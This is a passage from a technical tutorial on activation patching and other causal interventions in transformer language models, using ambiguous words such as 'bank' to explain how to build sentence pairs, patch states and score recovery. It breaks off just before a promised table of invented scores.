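# Causal interventions on token-level representations in language models

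## Words, positions and layers in a transformer

In a causal intervention on a token-level representation, a researcher runs a language model on a sentence, changes what the model has computed at one word, and measures whether its predictions change. If they do, that computation plays a part in producing the output, whereas observation alone could show only that the two are correlated. Ambiguous words suit these experiments well because their meaning can change while their spelling stays the same, and dictionaries already list their senses. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "she put cash in the bank" and "she fished from the bank".

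Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the design behind most current language models. Most of it uses models with downloadable weights, because the experimenter has to change values inside the model as it runs.

### Tokens, states and layers

A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The list has 50,257 entries for GPT-2, 256,000 for Gemma 2 2B and 248,320 for Qwen 3.5 2B Base, according to *ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026). A common word such as "bank" is usually a single token, while a rare word may split into several. A token's position is its place in the input.

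At every position, the model holds a vector, which is a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 Small). The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model learned in training and looks up for each token. Each layer of the model, of which GPT-2 Small has 12, then updates the vectors at all positions. The vector at one position after one layer is called a state, and papers also call it a "hidden state" or "residual-stream activation". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) describes the run as a grid of states, with tokens along one side and layers along the other. A ten-token sentence in a 12-layer model has 120 states, and an experimenter can intervene on any of them.

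Each layer changes a state by addition. Write h(i, l) for the state at position i after layer l. Then

h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where a is the output of the layer's attention and m the output of its MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside the layer). Unrolling the formula gives a running sum: the state equals the embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs have added so far. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat this additivity as central, because it lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate parts. It also has an awkward side. A layer can cancel earlier content only by adding its opposite, so the state at "bank" halfway up the stack may still hold the word's identity, its grammatical role and its place in the sentence along with its sense. Anyone who replaces that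 state replaces all of this at once.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions, using several heads in parallel. Each head multiplies every state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update "bank", a head takes the dot product of the query at "bank" with the key at each position it can attend to, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then adds up the values, weighted accordingly, and a final matrix maps the sum back to the size of the state. If a head at "bank" gives most of its weight to "fished", most of what it adds at "bank" comes from "fished".

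The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the state by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and maps the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the MLP's neurons. At "bank", they can use information from other words only if attention has already brought it there.

After the last layer, the model converts the state at each position into probabilities for the next token. Its prediction after "She fished from the bank and" therefore comes from the final state at "and", and "bank" affects that prediction only through attention.

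### What a state can depend on

GPT-2, Gemma, Llama and most other text generators set the attention weight on later positions to zero, so information moves only from left to right. The prediction of a token can therefore depend only on the tokens before it, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes. In "The bank was muddy" and "The bank was closed", the states at "bank" are identical at every layer because the cue, the word that settles the sense, comes later.

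The same rule limits how far an intervention can spread. A change to the state at "bank" after layer 8 affects the states at "bank" in later layers and, through attention in layer 9 and above, the positions to its right. It never affects "The", which comes earlier. No attention follows the last layer, so a change to the final state at "bank" affects only the prediction of the next token.

Masked models such as BERT learn by filling in hidden words, and each position can attend to words on both sides. In "The bank was muddy", the state at "bank" can therefore take on information from "muddy". Some early intervention studies used BERT, and their findings about which positions matter do not carry over directly to left-to-right models.

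### "Bank" through the layers

The embedding depends only on the token, so "bank" has the same embedding in every sentence. GPT-2 also adds a position vector, so in that model "bank" starts from the same vector only when it is at the same position. Context first affects the vector in the first attention layer.

Liu and Han followed the process in GPT-2 Small with a paragraph that contains "bank" four times, twice for the institution and twice for the river's edge. They used independent component analysis, a statistical method that searches for directions along which the states do not follow a bell curve. They labelled the directions by hand and listed the five strongest at each occurrence and layer. At the embedding, all four lists are the same. After "sitting on the grassy", labels such as "Water" appear, followed in higher layers by "Crouch, Sit" and "Body Movement". After "Maya stopped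 at the", the labels become financial, even though the check and the cash come later. Liu and Han attribute this to the preceding text. The more common sense of "bank" probably contributes too, since a finance label heads the list at all four occurrences after the first layer.

One of the river uses shows how easily an experimenter could mislabel the data. Its paragraph ends by contrasting a bank full of counters and vaults with a bank "of earth holding the river in place". A human reader can easily tell that the second bank is a riverbank, but when GPT-2 reaches that word, it has processed only the counters and vaults, and the strongest components still include "Financial" and "Investment". Liu and Han also did not find a single finance-versus-river direction in these lists. Each state mixed meaning with local grammar, position and wider topic.

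The results are clearer when the cue comes directly before the word. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) compares "The steep bank was" with "The closed bank was" in Phi-2, a small open model, by translating the difference between two internal states into vocabulary words. At "bank", one side of the difference yields "slopes, erosion, steep" and the other "doors, branch, closed". The two senses have separated, but the lists also include the cue words, so part of the difference may be a trace of "steep" or "closed" rather than a sense of "bank".

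In Llama and Qwen models, separation grows with depth at first and then shrinks in the late layers, according to earlier measurements cited in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026). That paper's own experiments show that the late states still affect predictions even as they move closer together.

Timing matters because later words in turn draw on "bank". In *Racing Thoughts*, Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024) gave the chat version of Gemma-2-9B prompts in which a speaker holding a fishing rod (the cue) sees a bank, then asked, "Is it a geographical feature?" They added unrelated sentences to make the task harder. The model passed only if it also answered correctly when asked whether the bank was a financial institution. Attention from the question to "bank" peaked in the middle layers, and by about layer 20 the eventual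 answer was visible at the last position. When Lepori and colleagues blocked attention to the cue, five layers at a time, accuracy fell only when the blocked layers were in roughly the first half of the network. They explain this as a race in which "bank" must absorb the cue before the question words draw on "bank", or the answer goes wrong.

However, the blocking experiment cut off all the other words from the cue, including the question words, so by itself it cannot show that the information travelled through "bank". One way to test this is to change the state at "bank" directly.

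### Probes and interventions

The older way to study a state is to train a probe. The researcher collects states at "bank" from many sentences, labels each with its sense, and fits a simple classifier, often a linear one, to predict the label. High accuracy on new sentences shows that the information is present, but Barez and colleagues warn against concluding more. The probe may have picked up something that only correlates with the label, and a flexible enough probe can succeed by exploiting noise. A common check is to retrain the probe on random labels and see how accurate it still is. Even when the probe has found the word's sense, later layers may never use that information.

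*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the last problem with a tiny network that adds three integers. Its middle layer holds three numbers: the sum of the first two inputs, the sum of all three, and the third input alone. For the input (1, 2, 3) these are 3, 6 and 3. A probe recovers the sum of the first two inputs perfectly on every input, and also the third integer, so it looks as if the network adds the first two integers and then adds the third. But the output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is a copy of the second number in the middle layer, and the other two have no effect on it.

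An intervention shows this. For the input (4, 5, 6), the middle layer holds 9, 15 and 6. Replacing the first 3 in the original run with the 9 leaves the answer at 6, but replacing the 6 with the 15 changes the answer to 15.

Results from trained models are less clear-cut. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they instructed to answer True-or-False questions deceptively. They split the model's states into features with a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a state as a sum of a few learned directions. Removing 16 features that the probe weighted heavily and to which the output was also sensitive flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing 16 random features flipped 1%. Some of the gap between the first two sets is due to selection,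 since the researchers chose the first set partly for its influence on the output. On held-out statements, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The features favoured by the probe did affect the model's answers, but their weight in the probe was a poor guide to the size of that effect.

How well a probe can decode information from a state can be a poor guide to whether that state affects the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in a vision transformer that counts objects, replacing final-layer states had no effect even though probes could decode the count from them. Replacing middle-layer states flipped the prediction, although probes could decode little about the count from those states.

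When an intervention on a state changes the model's output, it shows that something in that state matters, but not which information. With "steep bank" and "closed bank", it could be the sense of "bank" or leftover information about the adjective. The model may also use the information even if the output stays the same, because another part of the network may contain a copy.

Experimenters have three main ways to change a state. In patching, they replace it with the state that the model computed at the same word in another sentence. They can also shift the state by adding a vector that points from one sense toward the other. In ablation, they set a neuron, an attention head or part of the state to zero or to an average value. All three methods can produce states that the model would never reach on ordinary text, and Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) point out in *Addressing Divergent Representations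 from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that researchers often don't test for this.

### Where the method came from

Two lines of work in 2020 brought these experiments into the study of language models. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) used mediation analysis, a method from medical statistics that separates direct effects from indirect ones. For example, a drug may affect a patient directly, or it may cause headaches that lead the patient to take aspirin, which has its own effects. Vig and colleagues treated neurons and attention heads as intermediate causes, like the aspirin. In their example, "he" has a probability of 3.1% after "The nurse said that" and "she" has 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rises to about 13.1. To measure how much one neuron contributes to that change, they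 kept "nurse" in the sentence and set only that neuron to the value it takes with "man". They found that relatively few components accounted for much of the effect.

The other line of research tested whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Geiger, Richardson and Potts introduced the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020). They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "pugs" and "dogs", sometimes under negation. Probes found the relation between the two words at 34 of the 36 locations they examined. The researchers then took the state at one promising location, the swapped word after layer 3, and exchanged it between every pair of examples, about 7 million times. Within several groups of examples, BERT's answers changed as the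 algorithm predicts. The largest group had 98 examples, far more than expected by chance but a small part of the roughly 2,600 in the dataset.

In 2022 Meng and colleagues applied the idea to facts and called it causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, and then restored single states from the clean run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one state, at layer 15 on the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. An effect at the end of the prompt was unsurprising, since the model makes its prediction there, but this state had a large effect from the middle of the sentence.

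The details of that result depend on the noise. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) repeated the MLP part of the analysis, swapping in a comparable subject instead of adding noise, and the peak around layer 16 was no longer prominent. They suspect that noise puts the model in states that normal text never produces, and they recommend swapping subjects instead.

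Researchers have not settled on one name for patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for it. They advise against "causal tracing" in particular, because some papers use it for patching in general and others only for the version with noise.

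## Writing sentence pairs that differ in word sense

The result of any patching method depends on the sentences used. Experimenters usually work with a pair, using a state from the model's run on one sentence (the source) to alter its run on the other (the base). The two sentences should differ in the sense of one word, the target word, and in as little else as possible.

Matched sentence pairs are easier to write for word senses than for most distinctions because both sentences can contain the same target word, whereas experiments on facts or grammar usually have to change it, for example from one city to another. If the word is also in the same position, it starts from the same vector in both sentences, and any difference between its later states must come from the context. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) rely on this property in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual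 Individuation*, using words such as "current", which can refer to a flow of electricity, a flow of seawater or a type of account.

Marques and colleagues also fix the categories before extracting any states, because a researcher who chooses them afterwards can pick whichever grouping separates the states best. They avoid broad categories such as "Geography", which would mix texts about ocean currents with economic uses of the word.

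Each sense of an ambiguous word makes different next words likely. After "The bank was", for example, "flooded" is more likely if the bank is a river bank and "robbed" if it is a savings bank. An experimenter can therefore measure an intervention's effect from the model's next-word predictions, without training a classifier.

### Homonyms and polysemes

Homonyms have unrelated meanings, like the "bark" of a tree and of a dog, while polysemes have related ones, like "chicken" for the bird and for its meat. *RAW-C* (Trott and Bergen, 2021), which presents a dataset of ambiguous words in context, cites estimates that about 7% of English word forms are homonyms and as many as 84% are polysemes.

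The line between homonymy and polysemy is hard to draw. Two meanings can be judged by whether they share an origin or by whether they are related in concept, and the results can differ because related meanings drift apart over time. Trott and Bergen used two dictionaries, Merriam-Webster and the Oxford English Dictionary. They counted a word as a homonym if its meanings had separate entries, as with "bat", and as a polyseme if they shared one, as with "lamb" (the animal or the meat). The dictionaries differed only on "drill", but for three of the 115 words neither dictionary separated the two meanings. One of the three was "novel", as in "best-selling novel" and "thick novel".

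Homonyms are the safer choice for a first experiment because their sense labels are rarely in doubt and their senses tend to predict very different words.

### Where to find senses and sentences

WordNet is the main sense inventory for English. Experts compiled it by hand, grouping synonyms into sets that each stand for one concept, and a word has one sense for every set it belongs to. Its distinctions can be very fine. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (Loureiro, Pilehvar and colleagues, 2020) notes that the noun "star" has eight senses, two of which differ mainly in whether the star is visible from Earth at night. The verb "run" has 41 senses. WordNet is most useful for choosing target words and checking how far apart their senses are.

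SemCor contains 37,176 sentences that annotators tagged with WordNet senses. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) uses it to study all four combinations of same or different word with same or different meaning. The study includes 407 nouns and verbs that have at least two senses and at least five sentences for each sense. The senses also had to score below 0.50 on Wu-Palmer similarity, which measures how close two senses are in WordNet's hierarchy. SemCor suits surveys like this one, which cover many words, but is less suited to a close study of one word because it has few examples of most senses.

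Loureiro and colleagues built the CoarseWSD-20 dataset from Wikipedia. They chose 20 nouns with 53 easily distinguished senses in total and collected sentences in which the noun links to the page for one of those senses. Each noun has on average 1,160 training sentences and 510 test sentences, enough to check whether a result from hand-written sentences also holds in natural text.

The senses of "bank" are very unbalanced in CoarseWSD-20. The training set has 1,061 sentences for the financial sense and only 46 for the river sense, so a classifier that always answers "financial" is right 95.2% of the time on the test set. "Crane" is better balanced, with 211 sentences about the machine and 161 about the bird. All the text is in lower case, so Apple the company appears as "apple", which a tokenizer may treat differently. The words that show which sense is meant often come after the noun, so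 a left-to-right model cannot use them when it represents the noun. For this reason, *Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) used masked models on CoarseWSD-20, noting that word senses could not be studied reliably in left-to-right models. An experimenter who needs a left-to-right model can keep only the sentences in which those words come before the noun.

CoInCo (Concepts in Context) has no sense labels. Instead, it lists substitutes that people suggested for the content words of each sentence, with more than 15,000 target words in context according to *LexSubCon* (2021). Its main use is in scoring. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, give the example of "article" in "The reporter filed the article before noon", with the substitutes "story" (three votes), "piece" (two), "report" and "item". They then follow the probability of the whole group:

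score = log Σ w(y) · p(y)

where p(y) is the model's probability for substitute y and w(y) is its weight, proportional to the number of votes. After restricting the data to one-token substitutes, they had 5,161 cases. They had added a set of sense vectors to a small model, and strengthening one of them, which they chose using the model's own top predictions, raised the score in 89.8% of cases. A random vector did so in 50.6%. However, the average increase in the group's probability was only about 0.1% of its original value. The prompt also asked the model outright for a substitute, which is a different task from continuing a sentence.

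CoInCo can also provide rough sense labels. *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (2019) treats two uses of a word as different if they share no substitutes and as the same if at least 75% of their substitutes overlap. This labelled 19,060 pairs as different and 2,556 as the same. Some of the "different" pairs probably have the same meaning but received different synonyms. *Swords* (2021) reports that some CoInCo contexts repeat a sentence and others have text missing, so duplicates should be removed before splitting the data into training and test sets.

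### Building a matched pair

RAW-C comes closest to providing ready-made pairs. It has four sentences for each word, two per sense, and they usually differ by a single word: "He saw a fruit bat", "He saw a furry bat", "He saw a wooden bat" and "He saw a baseball bat". But these sentences end at the target, so the experimenter has to add something for the model to predict.

A pair that works for "bank" is

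The river bank was

The savings bank was

with "flooded" and "robbed" as the two possible next words. The scored position, where the experimenter reads the prediction, is "was".

The target word should be a single token. If the tokenizer splits it, information about the sense may be spread over several states, and it is unclear which to replace. Rozner and Shain had a related problem when they fine-tuned a model on one sentence to replace a word, then checked which other sentences the change spread to. Their method distinguished the "-er" of "teacher" from the "-er" of "taller", but much less well when the words took up several tokens.

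"Bank" should also have the same position in both sentences, so that a script that copies by position copies the right word. In GPT-2, both occurrences then get the same position vector too. This requires the cues "river" and "savings" to have the same number of tokens, which the experimenter has to check for every model because tokenizers differ. Searching for the target's token by its spelling is unreliable, because some tokenizers encode a word differently at the start of a sequence than in the middle. Marques and colleagues instead record which characters the word occupies in the original text and look up the token that covers them.

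The cue to a word's sense has to come before the word itself, because a left-to-right model cannot use later text when it represents that word. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied Pythia, a family of left-to-right models, so they had to drop the verbs, a quarter of the RAW-C dataset, where the cue follows the verb ("broke the promise"). They kept the nouns, whose cue comes first ("marinated lamb").

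"Bank" is a noun in both sentences, so the grammar allows the same continuations in each. The words after the cue are also identical, because ending one sentence in "was" and the other in "had been" could by itself change the prediction.

The two continuation words should each be one token and have the same grammatical form, and each should fit one sense much better than the other. For "bank", "robbed" works well, but "flooded" is weaker because a savings bank can also flood. Adding up the probabilities of several words for each sense makes the result depend less on any one word.

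A simple score for a sentence is

S = log p(flooded) − log p(robbed)

Suppose a model gives "flooded" a probability of 0.4% and "robbed" 0.02% after "The river bank was". The score, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, is about 3. If the probabilities after "The savings bank was" are 0.05% and 1%, the score is about −3. The gap between the two sentences is then 6, and an intervention that moved the savings sentence to a score of 0 would close half of it. The score doesn't change if an intervention makes both words more likely by the same factor.

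### Three faulty pairs

Small changes to the wording can make a pair useless or misleading.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| The bank with the reeds was | The bank with the vault was | Cue after the target |
| The pilot saw the bank | The pilot had to bank | Noun against verb |
| The river bank was | The old savings bank was | Shifted position |

When two sentences differ only after "bank", as with "reeds" and "vault", a left-to-right model has the same state at "bank" in both. Copying that state from one sentence to the other changes nothing at any layer, and a careless experimenter might conclude that the model does not store the sense at the word. The model may still predict "robbed" after the second sentence, because "was" can attend to "vault" directly. It is easy to write such a pair by mistake. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent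 representations in ambiguous word pairs* gives "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing" as an example of patching sentences, and these also differ only after "bank".

The pilot sentences have the target in the same place. The model's predictions will differ a great deal, but much of the difference will come from grammar. Words like "left" and "sharply" become likely after the verb, and "of" or a full stop becomes likely after the noun. Replacing the state could shift the prediction from one set of continuations to the other without showing anything about how the model handles meaning.

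In the last pair, "bank" is the third word of one sentence and the fourth of the other. A script that copies the state at the third word of the second sentence into the first replaces the state of "bank" with that of "savings". This may well raise the probability of "robbed", which would look like a success. Matching by word instead of position avoids the error, but in GPT-2 the copied state still carries information about the wrong position.

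### Checking the model and varying the cues

Before intervening, the experimenter should run both sentences unmodified and compare the scores. If the model does not distinguish the senses, there is no score difference for the intervention to remove, so a null result is uninformative. This is a risk with very small models. Rivière and Trott measured the distance between the target's states in pairs of RAW-C sentences. In the 14-million-parameter Pythia, these distances explained 15% of the variance in human ratings of how related the uses are, compared with 52% in the 410-million-parameter version.

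A strict check requires "flooded" to score higher than "robbed" in the river sentence and lower in the savings sentence. This may reject usable pairs, because one sense of a word is often much more common and its continuation can score higher in both sentences. RAW-C includes human estimates of which sense dominates, which help identify such words. A looser check only requires the score of "flooded" relative to "robbed" to be higher in the river sentence than in the savings sentence, by a margin that the experimenter should set in advance.

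The number of rejected pairs is worth reporting because it can be large. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* started with 190 candidate homonym pairs and kept 66 to 86 for patching, depending on the model. One of its checks required a KL divergence above 1.0 between the next-token predictions. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, but not whether the difference is related to word sense.

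Even in a pair that passes, the gap may come from the cue. Rivers flood, so "river" could make "flooded" likely even without "bank". Replacing the target with a neutral noun, as in "The river site was" and "The savings site was", gives a rough idea of how much the cue contributes by itself. Copying the state at "bank" could also copy some information about "river", as with "steep" and "closed".

Using several cues for each sense helps with both problems, especially if the cues have little in common apart from the sense. For "bank", the cues could be "river", "muddy" and "grassy" for one sense, and "savings", "merchant" and "investment" for the other. RAW-C's four sentences per word form six pairs, four with different senses and two with the same sense. Copying a state from "furry bat" to "fruit bat" shows how much the prediction changes when the cue changes but the sense stays the same. Copying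 from "wooden bat", which also changes the sense, should have a clearly larger effect.

The cue's form and position also affect which attention heads attend to it. In the smallest Pythia model, Rivière and Trott found two heads that attended strongly from a noun to the adjective before it, as in "friendly lamb". In "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly" but the other switched mainly to "of". Cues that were verbs or nouns elsewhere in the sentence drew attention from almost entirely different heads. The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that handled all these forms. An experiment with one sentence frame, particularly on a small model, may therefore reveal more about the frame than about word sense.

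Some interventions first have to learn something from data, such as a direction from the states of "bank" in its river sense to those in its financial sense. The test sentences should then use cues that were absent from training, because if "river" appears in both sets, the method can succeed by learning to detect that word.

Keeping whole words out of the training data tests whether a result generalizes to new words. "Bat", "crane", "seal" and "mole" can each mean an animal or something else, so a researcher looking for a general animal category could train on three of them and test on the fourth. Held-out words are also the right place to confirm a choice of layer or intervention strength, because a setting tuned on "bank" may work only for "bank".

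### The objection that senses are graded

Writing these pairs requires treating a word as having a few separate senses, and many linguists doubt that words work that way. "Runs" means something slightly different for a cheetah, a jaguar and a toddler, and it isn't obvious where one sense ends and another begins. Annotators also often disagree about which sense a word has. Loureiro and colleagues report that agreement on WordNet's fine-grained senses was between 64% and 80% in three older test sets. If people can't agree on the label, an intervention may fail to move the model from one sense to another only because the categories were poor.

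Trott and Bergen asked 77 students to rate how related two uses of a word are, from 0 ("totally unrelated") to 4 ("same meaning"). The median rating was 4 for two uses of the same sense, 2 for different senses of a polyseme, and 0 for different senses of a homonym. Average agreement between one rater and the others was 0.79, where 1 is perfect. So the objection is weak for homonyms like "bank" or "bat", whose senses people usually rate as totally unrelated, but it holds for polysemes like "lamb".

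Annotators disagree less when the sense inventory is coarser. When Loureiro and colleagues had annotators label 50 sentences for each noun in CoarseWSD-20, accuracy was at least 96% for 18 of the 20 nouns. The exceptions were "bass" at 90% and "club" at 86%. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of coarse inventories, because the researchers had picked senses that people could easily tell apart. But an intervention experiment can be just as selective, since it only needs some words with clearly separate senses.

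For polysemes, the experimenter can compare the size of the effect with RAW-C's rating for each pair. If a model represents meaning as graded, copying a state between two closely related uses should change its predictions less than copying between unrelated ones. The experimenter can also repeat the experiment with a different sense inventory. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) includes pairs of contexts labelled as same or different in meaning at both a coarse and a fine grain, which can be used to test whether a conclusion depends on how finely senses are divided.

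## Copying a word's state from one sentence to another

Once a sentence pair has passed these checks, the experimenter can patch it. For example, the base could be "The savings bank was" and the source "The river bank was". Copying the state of "bank" from the source into the base tests whether the difference the cue word makes to that state affects what the model predicts after "was".

### The procedure

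For a patch after layer 6, the steps are:

1. Run the model on the source sentence and store the state at "bank" after layer 6.
2. Run it on the base sentence without changes and record the score.
3. Run the base sentence again and, after layer 6, overwrite the state at "bank" with the stored one.
4. Let the remaining layers compute as usual.
5. Record the new score at "was" and compare it with the unpatched scores of both sentences.

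For position i and layer l, the overwriting step is

h(i, l; base) ← h(i, l; source)

The patch doesn't change the states at "The" and "savings", and it affects "was" only through attention to "bank". The states at "bank" in later layers also change, but they don't exactly match those of the source run. From layer 7 on, attention at "bank" can draw on "savings" again and partly undo the patch.

The patch cannot have any effect at the embedding, where the two vectors are identical, or after the last layer, where no layers remain to carry the change to "was". Experimenters therefore usually repeat the patch at every layer.

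Two checks catch most programming errors. First, overwriting "bank" with the base sentence's own state should change nothing. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a similar check, in which patching nothing reproduced the original probability exactly. Second, if the two sentences have the same number of tokens, overwriting every position after one layer with the source's states should give exactly the source's score.

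Very small effects may be rounding error. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) measured this error by repeating their runs in reverse order and in batches of 7 instead of 16.

### Scoring the effect

The score from the previous section, S = log p(flooded) − log p(robbed), works here as well. It equals the difference between the two words' logits, the raw outputs that the model converts into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this measure most when several measures disagree. Parts of the model add to the logits, so a given contribution changes the score by about the same amount whatever the score was before. In contrast, adding 2 to a word's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

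Recovery expresses the effect as a share of the gap between the sentences:

R = [S(patched) − S(base)] / [S(source) − S(base)]

With invented numbers, let the savings sentence score −2 and the river sentence 3, and suppose the patch raises the savings sentence to 0.5. Then

R = (0.5 + 2) / (3 + 2) = 0.5

Recovery is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it brings the base's score to the source's. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) notes that recovery can also fall outside this range.

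The score can rise because "flooded" becomes more likely or because "robbed" becomes less likely. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that merely damages the model can produce the second effect. In the example, a patch that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would bring the score to 0. Recovery would then be 0.4, almost as high as the 0.5 from the successful patch. The two log-probabilities are therefore worth reporting separately.

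KL divergence guards against this by comparing the whole prediction:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

where the sum runs over all tokens y. Zhang and Nanda define the effect of a patch as the amount by which it reduces the divergence from the source's prediction, D(source ‖ base) − D(source ‖ patched). Dividing by the first term gives a second form of recovery:

R(KL) = 1 − D(source ‖ patched) / D(source ‖ base)

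If the divergence falls from 1.2 to 0.9 (again invented numbers), this recovery is 0.25. It can be lower than the recovery computed from log-probabilities because "river" also changes the probabilities of many words unrelated to flooding or robbery. A patch that made the prediction much worse would probably make it negative. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* uses a different ratio of KL divergences, which becomes infinite when a swap reproduces the source's prediction exactly.

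Some studies instead count how often the patched model's top prediction is the source's answer. This works for questions with a single right answer, but after "The savings bank was", neither "flooded" nor "robbed" is likely to be the top prediction. The count could stay at zero even if patching changed their log-probabilities a lot.

### Pairs with a very small gap

Recovery becomes unstable when the base and source have nearly the same score. Suppose nine pairs each have a gap of 5 and a recovery of 0.5, and a tenth has a gap of 0.05. If the patch moves the tenth pair's score by 0.5, its recovery is 10 and the average across all ten is 1.45. Dividing the total effect by the total gap avoids this problem and gives 23 / 45.05, or 0.51.

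Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, looked for circuits, small sets of connections that reproduce a model's behaviour, in GPT-2 Small's choice between singular and plural verbs. They divided each circuit's error by the size of the full model's behaviour, and a perfect circuit scores 0. On one sentence, a circuit of 31 connections scored 0.267 and a larger one scored about 80. Extreme scores mostly came from sentences on which the full model's behaviour was close to zero. Before the division, the errors on these sentences tended to be smaller than on others.

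A common remedy is to drop pairs with small gaps. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) did this on one task and kept 229 of 256 pairs. The cutoff should depend only on the unpatched scores, so that experimenters cannot discard pairs whose results are inconvenient. *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?* (2026) mainly reports how often the patched model ranks the right candidate above the wrong one. This measure avoids dividing by the gap, but it ignores the size of the effect.

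### Sufficiency and necessity

Patching can go in either direction, and the results may differ. Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for copying a state from a sentence that shows some behaviour into one that does not, which tests whether the state is sufficient to produce the behaviour there. "Noising" goes the other way and tests whether the original state is necessary to keep the behaviour.

Suppose the behaviour is a preference for "flooded", and a model bases it on two signals, one from the cue and one from "bank". The outcome depends on how the model combines them.

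| What the model needs to prefer "flooded" | River state into savings sentence | Savings state into river sentence |
|---|---|---|
| A river signal from either word | Preference appears | Preference remains |
| River signals from both words | No preference appears | Preference disappears |

An experimenter who patched only the river sentence in the first row, or only the savings sentence in the second, would wrongly conclude that "bank" doesn't matter. Real models combine signals in a graded way, but the same asymmetry can appear in their recovery scores.

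Both sentences in a sense pair are uncorrupted, so each patch tests both sufficiency and necessity. Copying the river state into the savings sentence tests whether the river state is sufficient for "flooded" and whether the savings state was necessary for "robbed".

Recovery is best reported separately for each direction of copying. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) scores patches by the log-probabilities of "safer" and "riskier" and averages recovery over both directions. A recovery of 1 in one direction and 0 in the other would give the same average as 0.5 in both.

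Even if copying a state is enough to transfer a word's sense, the model may have worked out that sense elsewhere. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's activation restores the answer, even though the circuit also needs the head. Likewise, the state at "bank" after layer 6 includes any information that earlier layers copied there from "river".

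### The path around the patched word

In the running example, half of the gap remains, but a recovery of 0.5, or even 0, is compatible with a state at "bank" that fully encodes the river sense. The patched sentence still contains "savings", which "was" can attend to directly. By layer 6, the state at "was" may already contain some information from that cue.

The route that information takes between tokens can vary between models. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) studies rhyming couplets, in which the last word of the first line (the rhyme word) sets the rhyme for the second. In Gemma-3-27B, the effect of patching moves from the rhyme word to the following newline token at around layer 30. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the rhyme word remains effective, while patching the newline does almost nothing. Later words in those two models still depend on the rhyme word itself, so patching only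 the newline would miss the effect.

When patching leaves the output unchanged, the patched position may still hold the relevant information, because a second copy or a direct route to the cue can keep the output the same. Other parts of the model can also compensate for a change. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other parts made up for about 70% of a disrupted component's contribution. *PatchLens* (2026), which presents these methods to non-experts, therefore goes too far when it concludes from an unchanged output that the information "was encoded elsewhere".

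Choosing a base sentence that favours neither sense can weaken the competing route. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, used a similar approach with a word that keeps the same dictionary meaning. Their prompts mention going to "France or Spain for physics, or Germany or France for math" and end with "She will go to France", which could refer to either plan. They copied the state of "France" from a place where the order of the countries linked it to physics or to maths into the ambiguous last "France". This made the matching continuation more likely in models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families. Because the word was the same each time, the shift must have come from contextual information in its state.

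For "bank", a neutral base could be "The old bank was". Its score will probably favor the more common sense, so the comparison needs an unpatched run of this base. Patching in the river and savings states should then move the score in opposite directions.

Path patching is more precise because the replacement affects only one chosen later component. It can distinguish between information that reaches "was" directly from the cue and information that reaches it through "bank". Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with whole states and using path patching last, to test how the parts found earlier interact.

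### Patching the word, the cue and both

A simpler way to measure the competing route is to patch the cue as well. If the token counts match, this requires only two extra runs. The first replaces the state at "savings" with the state at "river", and the second replaces the states at both "savings" and "bank". The scores below are invented and continue the example, with all patches applied after layer 6.

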